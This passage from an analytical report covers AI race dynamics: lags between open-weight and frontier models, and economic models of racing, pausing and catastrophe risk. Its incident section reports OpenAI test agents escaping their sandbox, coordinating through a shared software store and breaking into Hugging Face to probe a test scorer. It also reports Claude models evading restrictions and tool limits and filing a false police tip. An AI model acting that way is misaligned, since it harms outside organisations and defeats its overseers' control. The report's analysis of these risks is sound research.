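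Both versions treat diffusion as steady, which fits distillation and staff moves fairly well. Theft of a model's files is more sudden. If a thief copies the leader's newest model on the first day of a pause, the follower has an equal system that day, whatever its values of a and d. The formula also assumes that the leader stops completely. A leader that only slows down keeps producing new work for the follower to copy, and Gan treats that case separately.

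### Measured lags

Several groups have measured something close to the raw lead by taking a follower's score on a set of tests and finding when a leading model first scored as high.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. On December 3, 2026, the best publicly available model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

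When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, the model's lag was 64 days, which is how long that level of capability took to become downloadable. The lag then grew to 93 days, the age of the best level that anyone can download now, because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Ergo 175. There is no obvious trend in these release lags.

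Epoch AI, a research group, smooths out some of this variation by averaging over time. On its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in an earlier estimate. The gap in index points was about 8, compared with about 7 in the earlier estimate, so open-weight developers had not lost or gained much ground.

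SCSP used the same index to compare countries instead of types of release, reading approximate values off Epoch AI's chart. The gap between the best American and the best Chinese model fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 appeared, then grew to about 9 points by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. Chinese developers made their big gain before 2025, and the gap has gone up and down since. Extending the earlier trend in a straight line would have predicted a Chinese lead that did not happen.

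General indexes are a poor measure of any particular danger, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

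The range of 4 to 7 months comes from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Their difficulty runs from the level of a technically minded novice to that of an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

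In the other kind of test, the model has to break into a simulated network and cross it without help. An attack on one such network, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. It kept up with the newer Opus 4.6 until the eleventh step and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stall because it can't keep to a long plan, even if it has the technical skill for the next step.

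A later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber.

### What the measured lags leave out

A lag measured in months can hide a large difference in capability. By the time GLM-5.2 matched models from February 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever recorded, both in April. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. Every measure of this kind has the same limitation, because a lag can be measured only for levels that a follower has already matched. If followers take two years to reach some level, the figures will not show a two-year lag until those two years are over.

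Benchmarks may also make followers look closer to the frontier than they are. Developers can train for a well-known public test, or its questions may end up in the training data, and the score then rises faster than the ability it is meant to measure. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, compared results on nine public benchmarks with results on eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Inflated public scores may not explain the whole difference, because the two sets may also differ in other ways, such as which skills they test. Distillation could also inflate scores without any intent to cheat, because a developer that copies selected skills will probably choose the ones that customers want and benchmarks test.

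Gan's inference depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. If we keep the AI Futures Project's catch-up time of a year and use a raw lead of three months, close to Raschka's figure for Kimi, diffusion would have to account for 98 percent of the follower's progress. With a raw lead of nine months, as on the private benchmarks, it would account for 45 percent.

Old benchmarks can hide how far a follower is behind. Once the leading models solve nearly all of a test, their scores can barely rise, so a follower can appear level with them when it isn't. A harder test fixes this, but its scores can't be compared with those from earlier years. AISI used only 70 of its 96 short tasks so that it could compare new models with old ones. It then checked the result on the full set with a larger budget per attempt, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

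A low price can make a follower more formidable than its lag suggests. At advertised prices, a full-length run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so $85 would pay for about 70 runs of V4-Pro. Repeated runs help when a weaker model succeeds occasionally and the user can recognise a success, but they don't help with a step the model can never manage. Prices also change, and they may not reflect the cost of running a model on rented or private machines.

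These comparisons also leave out some of the closest followers. Raschka, AISI and Epoch AI compare open-weight models with closed ones, so a developer that keeps its weights private and trails the leader by a few weeks does not appear as a follower. In the race models, leaders hurry because of close rivals. A government that looked only at how far open-weight models lag could overestimate how much time the leader thinks it has.

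The largest unknown is what the leaders have not released. The frontier includes these private models, but outsiders can only date models they can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Correcting the lag requires knowing how long both the leader and the follower had their models before release. For example, using invented figures, if Anthropic had a model at Kimi K3.1 Pro's level for 60 days before releasing it, and Moonshot had Kimi for 20 days before publishing the weights, the true lag between the two developers would be 64 + 60 − 20 = 104 days, instead of 64.

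How long a leader keeps a model to itself also affects which routes are open. Competitors can't distill a model they can't query, so large-scale distillation has to wait for a release, but thieves and departing employees don't. In the meantime, the leader can use the model for its own research and pull further ahead without any change in the public figures. The AI Futures Project has proposed a rule that would let developers use a model for AI research only if its training had finished some months earlier, perhaps nine. The group expects that the public would then often get a model before its developer could use it to build the next one. Competitors could also start distilling it before then.

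## When danger depends on the most advanced system

If only the most advanced system is dangerous, a follower affects the risk only if it changes how far or how fast the leader advances. Fudenberg and Koh studied this effect in two models, each with two competing firms and a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

### When a firm stops

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance at the same fixed speed until they stop. A firm that stops cannot restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology level and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, disaster strikes at a hazard rate λ, which depends only on the frontier and never falls as the frontier rises.

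Consider a firm whose rival has already stopped. Let π be its yearly profit and r the discount rate, so that stopping now is worth π/r. If the firm continues for a short time dt, its profit in every later year grows by a fraction m × dt, where m is the proportional growth in profit per unit of progress. It also loses everything with probability λ × dt. The net gain from continuing is

(m − λ) × (π/r) × dt

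so the firm continues while m is greater than λ, and stops when the hazard catches up. The discount rate scales the gain and the loss equally, so a more patient firm doesn't stop any sooner.

The rival's level matters because it affects m. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's own progress is worth at least as much, proportionally, when its rival is more advanced. With this assumption, they can bound how far the frontier advances.

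The lower limit is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had stayed at the starting point. The last firm still developing has a rival at or above that point, so it has at least as much reason to continue as it would in that case.

The upper limit is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had just stopped at the same level. If both firms reach this level and one stops, the other sees this and stops too, because it has no reason to continue. Either firm can therefore end the danger without falling behind, and neither gains by going further.

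In one of their examples, the firms compete for shares of a prize. A firm's own progress increases its prize at a rate of 0.3 per unit, and when the firms are level, progress also wins market share worth another 0.5, so m is 0.8. The hazard at frontier level T is 0.2 × e^(0.4T), which reaches 0.8 when T is 3.5. If the rival is stuck at the start, it soon has little market share left to lose, and the leader stops at 1.9. If the two firms could agree to stop at the level best for both, they would count only the 0.3, because share that one takes from the other is no gain to them together, and they would stop at 1.0.

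| Where the frontier stops | Level | Probability of disaster on the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best level for the two firms together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower limit under competition | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper limit under competition | 3.5 | 78% |

Fudenberg and Koh chose these values to draw their graphs, so the percentages don't measure how dangerous AI is. But the comparison shows how much a follower can affect the risk without doing anything dangerous itself. With these values, in the equilibrium where one firm is expected to stop first, both firms continue to the upper limit.

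### Late news and distrust

The upper limit relies on each firm seeing immediately that the other has stopped. To study delay, Fudenberg and Koh use a simpler example in which the hazard is always 1, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers it at 0.25, and the discount rate is 0.1. With immediate news both firms would stop at once, because 1 is greater than 0.5. The possible outcomes have these values, in multiples of a firm's current yearly profit:

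- Both firms stop now: 1/0.1 = 10
- Both race until disaster: 1/(0.1 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 1.18
- One stops and the other never does: 1/(0.1 + 1 + 0.25) = 0.74 for the firm that stopped

A firm that stops first risks losing 0.44 and might gain as much as 8.8, so stopping can be worthwhile even if the rival is slow to notice. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium only when the average delay in noticing exceeds 15 units of time, although disaster strikes after one unit on average. With shorter delays, both firms stop in every equilibrium. Each would still prefer to stop second, because the firm that stops second gains ground until it notices that the first has stopped. This incentive can push the frontier past the upper limit, by an amount that shrinks toward zero as firms notice sooner.

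Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm might be a type that never stops, whatever happens. If news takes two units of time on average, the example gives the following results:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What rational firms do |
| --- | --- |
| Below 9% | Race until disaster, in every equilibrium |
| 9% to 17% | Either stop together at once or race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Become less and less likely to race forever as trust rises |

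If each firm has a 50 percent chance of being the type that never stops, for instance, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 percent. But there is a 75 percent chance that at least one of the two firms is that type, which makes disaster certain. Trust between firms can therefore prevent disaster only when both are willing to stop.

Faster news can also make things worse. If two firms plan to stop on the same day, each may be tempted to carry on until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Waiting for confirmation is less dangerous when news is fast, because the danger continues for less time. When each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8 percent, stopping together is an equilibrium as long as the average delay is more than about 2.3 units. For delays between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Once the delay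 falls to about 0.56, news is fast enough that a firm benefits from stopping first.

These thresholds are low because disaster is so likely in the example that almost any chance of ending the race is worth taking. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know the hazard. In practice, a developer that believes the danger is small would keep going just as the irrational type does, and a rival would struggle to tell them apart. AI developers disagree far more openly about the danger than about whether they want to survive, so a race seems more likely to continue because of such beliefs than because of irrationality.

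### When a pause leaves the danger in place

A firm's incentives change if the danger persists after development stops. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider this at the end of *Racing to Ruin*, with a hazard that stays forever at the highest level the frontier has reached. Stopping then avoids only the increase in hazard that further progress would bring, and a firm stops when

m ≤ (increase in hazard per unit of progress) / (r + λ)

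Suppose the discount rate is 0.1 and each unit of progress adds 0.05 to the hazard. If the hazard is already 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.25, and a firm whose profit grows by 0.15 per unit stops. If the hazard is already 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.10, and the same firm keeps going because it has less expected future profit to lose.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model safety research as a threshold that rises at a fixed speed g, whatever the firms do. Both firms face a hazard only when the frontier is above the threshold, and the hazard depends on the size of that gap. Each firm can choose any speed from 0 to 1, and can pause and resume as it likes. If the threshold rises at 0.5 per unit of time and the frontier is 0.3 above it, a pause must last 0.6 units for the threshold to catch up and the danger to end. Once the two are level, the firms can advance together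 at speed g without any danger, which is what pacing means in the model.

One firm is usually ahead of the other. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct for this case, the follower races at full speed until it draws level. Only the leader's level creates danger, so the follower can increase its profit without adding to the hazard. The leader advances to some chosen distance above the threshold, possibly zero, and then holds back until the follower catches up. Both firms then pace with safety.

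For a worked example, let a firm's own progress raise its profit at a rate α = 2, let its rival's lower it at δ = 1, and set the discount rate at 3 and the safety speed at 0.5. Let the hazard be a flat 0.9 whenever the frontier is above the threshold. (Fudenberg and Koh use a hazard that rises with distance, but choose it to give racing the same value as a flat 0.9.) For two firms that start level with each other and with safety, the values per unit of current profit are

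pacing forever = 1/(3 − 0.5 × (2 − 1)) = 0.400

racing forever = 1/(3 − (2 − 1) + 0.9) = 0.345

Both firms prefer pacing. Now suppose one firm is level with safety and the other is 0.1 behind. If the leader paces with safety while the follower races, the follower catches up in 0.2 units of time.

| What the leader does | What follows | Value to the leader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lets the follower draw level | Both pace | 0.370 |
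| Races at once | Both race | 0.345 |
| Lets the follower draw level | Both race | 0.340 |

The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would favor a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Dario Amodei agreed. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men, along with Amodei's doubt that anyone could enforce an agreement to pause. The two executives' positions fit this example, though a chief executive gives up little by publicly favoring a pause.

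### Three ranges of risk

The hazard determines which equilibria exist. When both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − δ), which is 0.5 in the example. If the hazard is lower than this difference, both firms are better off when both race, and they cannot sustain permanent pacing.

A firm that decides alone takes its rival's speed as given, so it does not count the harm its own speed does to the rival. Racing then raises its profit growth by (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example. If the hazard is above 1, a leader gains by holding back for a while even against a rival that always races, so perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium. If the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

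The lowest range is still dangerous. At a flat hazard of 0.4, both firms race, and disaster occurs after 2.5 units of time on average. Racing is worthwhile to the firms because their profits grow fast enough in the meantime, but the model leaves out the losses to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they took those losses into account.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If the safety threshold rises at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and perpetual racing is no longer possible at a hazard of 0.9. A firm that advances only as fast as the safety threshold is then moving at 80 percent of full speed, so it has less to gain by going faster.

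Pacing can also come too late. With the example's values, two equally advanced firms that are already above the threshold pause only if safety will catch up within about 0.12 units of time. If safety would take longer, they race, even though they would have paced from a safer starting point.

### What is left for the follower to do

The two models disagree about whether a distant follower is better than a close one.

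In the prize example from *Racing to Ruin*, holding the follower back makes the leader stop sooner, because the leader has little market share left to take from a distant rival. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, holding the follower back can make the leader race. With the values above, a leader level with safety waits for a follower that is 0.1 behind, but not for one that is more than about 0.29 behind. The follower's progress reduces the leader's profit during the wait, and the leader gets its reward only once the follower catches up, so racing is more profitable if the wait is too long.

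The results differ because the economists model profit differently. In the second model, progress raises a firm's profit at the same rate however far behind its rival is, so a larger lead doesn't weaken the leader's motive to advance. Real AI markets probably lie somewhere between these cases. A government that slowed a follower, hoping the leader would slow down too, would need to know which case was closer to reality, and it couldn't learn that from either model.

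Leaders may also hide their newest systems. In an extension of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each firm's new system stays secret for a fixed time before deployment. A firm that secretly races for time L builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. Pacing fails at any delay in the low range of hazard, survives any delay in the high range, and in between survives only if the delay is short. With the example's values, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about 0.61 units, by which time a cheating firm would be 0.30 ahead. The average time to disaster at that hazard is 1.11 units, so pacing would fail if systems stayed secret for just over half that time. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the companies could shorten the delay.

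For simplicity, they also assume that a hidden system creates no danger until its developer deploys it. Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 contradict that assumption.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model behind most of the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

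The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they had to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a string of text called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they could all install software from the same internal store and found that they could leave messages for each other in it. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93 percent came from those 198.

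METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had joined the attack. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group.

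Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting the software. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and expected the automatic scorer to check how they got each flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but over 90 percent of the agents already active on the message board joined in. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they got the flags, so the attack could not have improved their results.

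The agents' intrusion was serious but far from catastrophic. At Hugging Face, they ran code on dozens of servers, gained administrator-level access to several clusters, and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. They then gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. METR had agreed not to assess the extent of the damage, so this description is OpenAI's own.

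Fudenberg and Koh ask how quickly a rival learns what a developer is doing, but in this case OpenAI itself was slow to understand what its agents were doing. The first message dates from May 12, and an internal team noticed some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know what it meant. The agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers by July 11, and OpenAI did not link the attack to its own agents until July 20, nine days later.

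The case supports part of the view that danger starts with the most advanced systems. A leading developer's unreleased model caused the damage without any help from a follower or a customer, and a law that applied only to released models would not have covered it.

The incident fits less well with the minefield picture, in which one developer discovers the danger for everyone. OpenAI found that a training run behind the model had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating, and that the agents adopted goals from one another and rarely gave up on impossible tasks. The company had also reduced its usual safeguards for the test. Another developer could avoid the problem at the same level of capability by training and isolating its models differently, or it could repeat OpenAI's mistakes a year later. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model of comparable scale, also copied private data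 during the attack, so the failure was not unique to one system. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to have comparable capabilities soon.

### Anthropic's reports

On October 9, Anthropic reported a set of milder failures in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It said Claude models had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company attributed most of the actions to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when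 it should have stopped.

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police site for information about unsolved murders. Anthropic was having the model make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen webpages, and it filled in the site's form as if it might know something about a case. The site's records marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. They first heard of it from Anthropic in October and criticised the company for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Haiku 4.5 was one of Anthropic's smaller and older models by then, so this failure did not require a frontier system.

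Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than four earlier incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* traces all four to cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models included Mythos 5 and an internal research model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was also involved.

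Mythos 5 also caused trouble when AISI, an outside tester, ran it on a similar challenge with internet access deliberately switched on and its cyber safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the test's scope and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A leader's model can therefore fail wherever someone runs it, even if that person is a careful tester.

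### Why these cases cannot clear the followers

The public knows about these incidents largely because the companies looked for them, so this record does not establish that the leaders' systems are the dangerous ones. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its tests and found three of the four serious incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts it had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand transcripts. A developer that keeps poor records, or has nobody to read them, would have less to report even if its models behaved worse.

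Suppose a leader has ten such incidents and finds eight, while a follower has twenty and finds two. If both publish everything they find, the leader looks four times as dangerous as the follower when it is actually half as dangerous.

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide a fair comparison between developers, which would require incident rates as well as counts. Researchers would have to give models from several developers the same tasks, safeguards and internet access, and search the results equally hard. The models would also need to be equally capable, since a follower's current model may behave well only because it can't yet do what OpenAI's agents did.

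These incidents are also more hopeful than the disasters in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where the first disaster ends everything and nobody learns from a near miss. OpenAI survived its incident, locked away the model's weights and delayed its frontier training runs. A follower that reads the reports could fix the same weaknesses before its own models can exploit them. The follower decides whether to do so, but that decision has no effect on the risk in a theoretical model where only the leader is dangerous.

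## When every developer adds danger

If each developer's system carries its own hazard, a follower can cause a catastrophe, and any developer that speeds up endangers all the others. Fudenberg and Koh ruled this out by assuming that the hazard depends only on the frontier. Gan studies it in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models several equally capable developers in one country. The paper compares the speeds developers choose individually with how fast they would go under one speed for all.

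### The race

The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer has its own computers, whose total capacity doubles every six months, and decides once what share to use for capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent and customers get the rest. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the future value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, every developer keeps its business and one also wins a prize, which represents commercial leadership. Finishing early improves a developer's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it.

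Gan took the main inputs from the AI Futures Project: three companies, a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed, and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during takeoff. The group offered these figures as an example and said it was highly uncertain about them. The percentages that follow therefore come from an assumed scenario.

Cutting research lengthens the takeoff period less than proportionally because computing power keeps growing. If developers halve the share of computing power they devote to research, from 50 to 25 percent, the takeoff period lengthens from 18 to 22.1 months. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that a developer starting a year late could repeat the whole full-speed path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half.

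Delay gives safety research longer to work. Gan measures this benefit by the value of a month, V, which is the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes when everybody delays. If V is 2 percent, the month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.02. With the paper's inputs, V is high when developers rush and falls as they slow down, because there is less danger left to remove. A developer therefore keeps slowing down until V falls to what Gan calls the hurdle, the level at which the benefit of another month no longer outweighs its drawbacks.

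### What a month of delay costs

The hurdle depends on four quantities:

- N is the number of developers.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its value that a developer loses by finishing a month later.
- κ is the contest sensitivity. A month's head start multiplies a developer's odds of the prize against any one rival by e^κ.
- π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. If the prize is worth Π and each developer's business is worth B without it, π = Π/(Π + NB).

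Suppose all N developers are level and one of them considers finishing a month later. It carries one Nth of the industry's hazard, so its delay lowers the total by V/N. The delay costs it r in discounting. It also lowers its chance of the prize, which was 1/N, by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying this by Π and dividing by the developer's expected value, Π/N + B, gives a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)π/N. The developer accepts the month if

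V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

and multiplying both sides by N gives the racing hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule, all the developers delay together. The hazard falls by the full V, nobody's odds of the prize change, and the only cost is discounting, so the condition is

V ≥ r

Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, which makes the prize worth three times B. A month's delay then cuts a developer's chance of the prize from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, a loss of 2.5 percent of its expected value. Discounting raises the loss to 2.75 percent. The developer's own delay yields only a third of V, so V has to be at least 8.3 percent for the delay to be worthwhile, compared with 0.25 percent under the common rule.

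When developers race, they put half of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they put in 0.06 percent and finish in 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

Gan chose κ so that three racing developers would spend 50 percent on research, and took the 75 percent full-speed risk from the AI Futures Project, so the racing figures are not predictions. The model's contribution is the comparison with the common rule. The results are sensitive to κ, which nobody has measured. Halving κ gives the race a 49 percent risk, and doubling it gives 81 percent. When Gan reran the model with a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the racing hurdle fell to 1.7 percent a month, still about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. In that run, the common rule left a risk of 3.8 percent.

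Even the common rule maximises only the developers' joint value. It leaves out the losses everyone else would suffer in a catastrophe and customers' gains from getting better AI sooner.

Racing also offsets part of any improvement in safety. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and nobody changed speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the developers respond by raising their research share to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Requiring every developer to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety lowers the risk more, but only to 54 percent, because the developers then put all the rest into capability research.

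### Adding developers

More developers make each one race harder. In Gan's main version, N developers split a fixed industry hazard equally, so a newcomer can raise the risk only by making everyone race harder. In an alternative version, each developer adds the same hazard, a third of the three-developer industry's total. Gan reports that total risk still rises with each added developer, up to the five tested. The approximate figures in the last column come from solving the paper's equations for the alternative version.

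| Developers | Research share | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability, fixed industry hazard | Catastrophe probability, fixed hazard per developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% | about 55% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% | about 83% |
| 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% | about 87% |

The research shares and takeoff periods in the table are from the main version. In that version, the risk stops rising at four developers because they have no computing power left to move into research.

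When each developer's hazard is fixed, the risk rises for a different reason, which is that additional developers add more danger than the others remove by slowing down. Beyond three developers, each slows down slightly because its expected share of the prize is smaller relative to what it could lose. With five, each spends roughly a third of its computing power on capability research, down from half with three. A regulator who saw every company slowing down could wrongly conclude that the industry was getting safer.

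In both versions, a new developer arrives with its own computers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among more firms, which is closer to breaking up a large company than to letting in a new one. Its firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm chooses how to split its resources between speed and safety, whereas Gan's developers can't change their safety share. With more firms, a larger part of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

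Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda said they do so "because other firms are racing." A firm that stays out would still suffer any catastrophe the others cause.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm would gain 10 from winning and lose 100 in a catastrophe, and that AGI has a 15 percent chance of causing one, whoever builds it. If the firm were the only builder, building AGI would be worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 to it, so it would prefer that nobody build AGI. But if two rivals are going to build it regardless, staying out is worth −15, while entering with a one-in-three chance of winning is worth about −12.2. The firm therefore enters, and it would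 do so even if its entry raised the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 17 percent.

The number of firms also determines whether extra resources are dangerous. Extra resources always bring AGI forward, but when there are few firms, they can also lower the risk of catastrophe because the firms spend some of them on safety. Above the critical number of firms, they raise it. In either case, a new entrant may help if it is a government project that puts safety ahead of speed, which UChicago Harris reports could make private competitors more cautious. The number of developers is therefore only a rough guide to danger, even in models where each one adds some.

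### Why the causes can't be separated

In Gan's model, competing developers go faster than the common rule for two reasons. They want to beat each other to the prize, and each ignores the danger that its speed creates for the others. Gan removes these causes one at a time, first by giving the prize to a random developer regardless of speed, and then by making each developer count the full harm that its research does to the whole industry.

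| What remains | Hurdle per month | Research share | Catastrophe probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contest and ignored hazard | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Ignored hazard only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (the common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest from the full race lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 63 of the 69 points (91 percent) between racing and the common rule. If the developers already count all the hazard, removing the contest lowers the risk only from 33 to 6 percent, or 39 percent of that gap. Removing the contest therefore accounts for an average of 65 percent of the gap across the two cases, in which it is removed either first or second.

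The order matters because the causes multiply. The racing hurdle is 3 × (0.25 + 2.5), where 0.25 is the effect of discounting, 2.5 is the effect of the contest, and the 3 comes from each developer counting only a third of the harm. Ignoring the rest of the harm triples the effect of any reason to hurry, so it raises the hurdle much more when developers are competing for the prize than when discounting is their only reason.

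For the same reason, the effects of separate policies don't add up. Making the prize independent of speed would save 63 points, and making each developer answer for the harm it risks to the others would save 42, but doing both would save only 69. The contest can also be the smaller cause. When Gan starts from a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if removed first and 20 percent if removed second, an average of 44 percent.

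### If everyone published immediately

Instant publication removes both causes. If every developer publishes each capability finding immediately, they all work from a single shared frontier. Nobody can get ahead, so the prize gives no reason to hurry. A developer that cuts its research enough to hold back the shared frontier by a month delays everybody by a month. The hazard falls by the full V, and the developer loses only r. This is the same condition as for the common rule, so the developers slow to the same pace without any rule on speed.

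Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this:

- A developer that publishes late has a head start until it does, which brings back part of the contest.
- Any research that developers keep private gives them a reason to speed up again.
- Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

Gan also assumes that contributing research harms a developer only through its effect on the shared frontier. In practice, the developer would also pay for the computing power, while its competitors shared the results. The AI Futures Project wants to use that expense deliberately, by having developers spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research and publish all of that work, with limited exceptions. They would then have little to gain from disguising capability research as safety research. The project acknowledges that a developer may respond by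 keeping its best methods out of its safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real systems.

The result shows only that complete and immediate sharing among developers would remove their reasons to race. It does not show that openness is safe, because the model leaves out users who could turn a published capability into a weapon, and because a country that published while its rival kept secrets would mostly help the rival.

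### Whether the first arrival ends the danger

In Gan's model, three developers all finish at the same moment, and the model includes no danger after that point, on the grounds that a system that surpasses human experts and is still under control could help make its successors safe. If one developer finishes well before another, the modeler has to decide how to treat the danger from the one still working.

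In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates the risk when a follower country starts six months behind. The baseline rule, first-arrival closure, is that all danger ends when either country finishes, and Gan also calculates the risk if each country stays dangerous until it finishes.

| Policy | Danger ends with the first arrival | Danger lasts until each finishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
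| The leader pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| The leader goes as slowly as it can while staying ahead | 67% | 67% |

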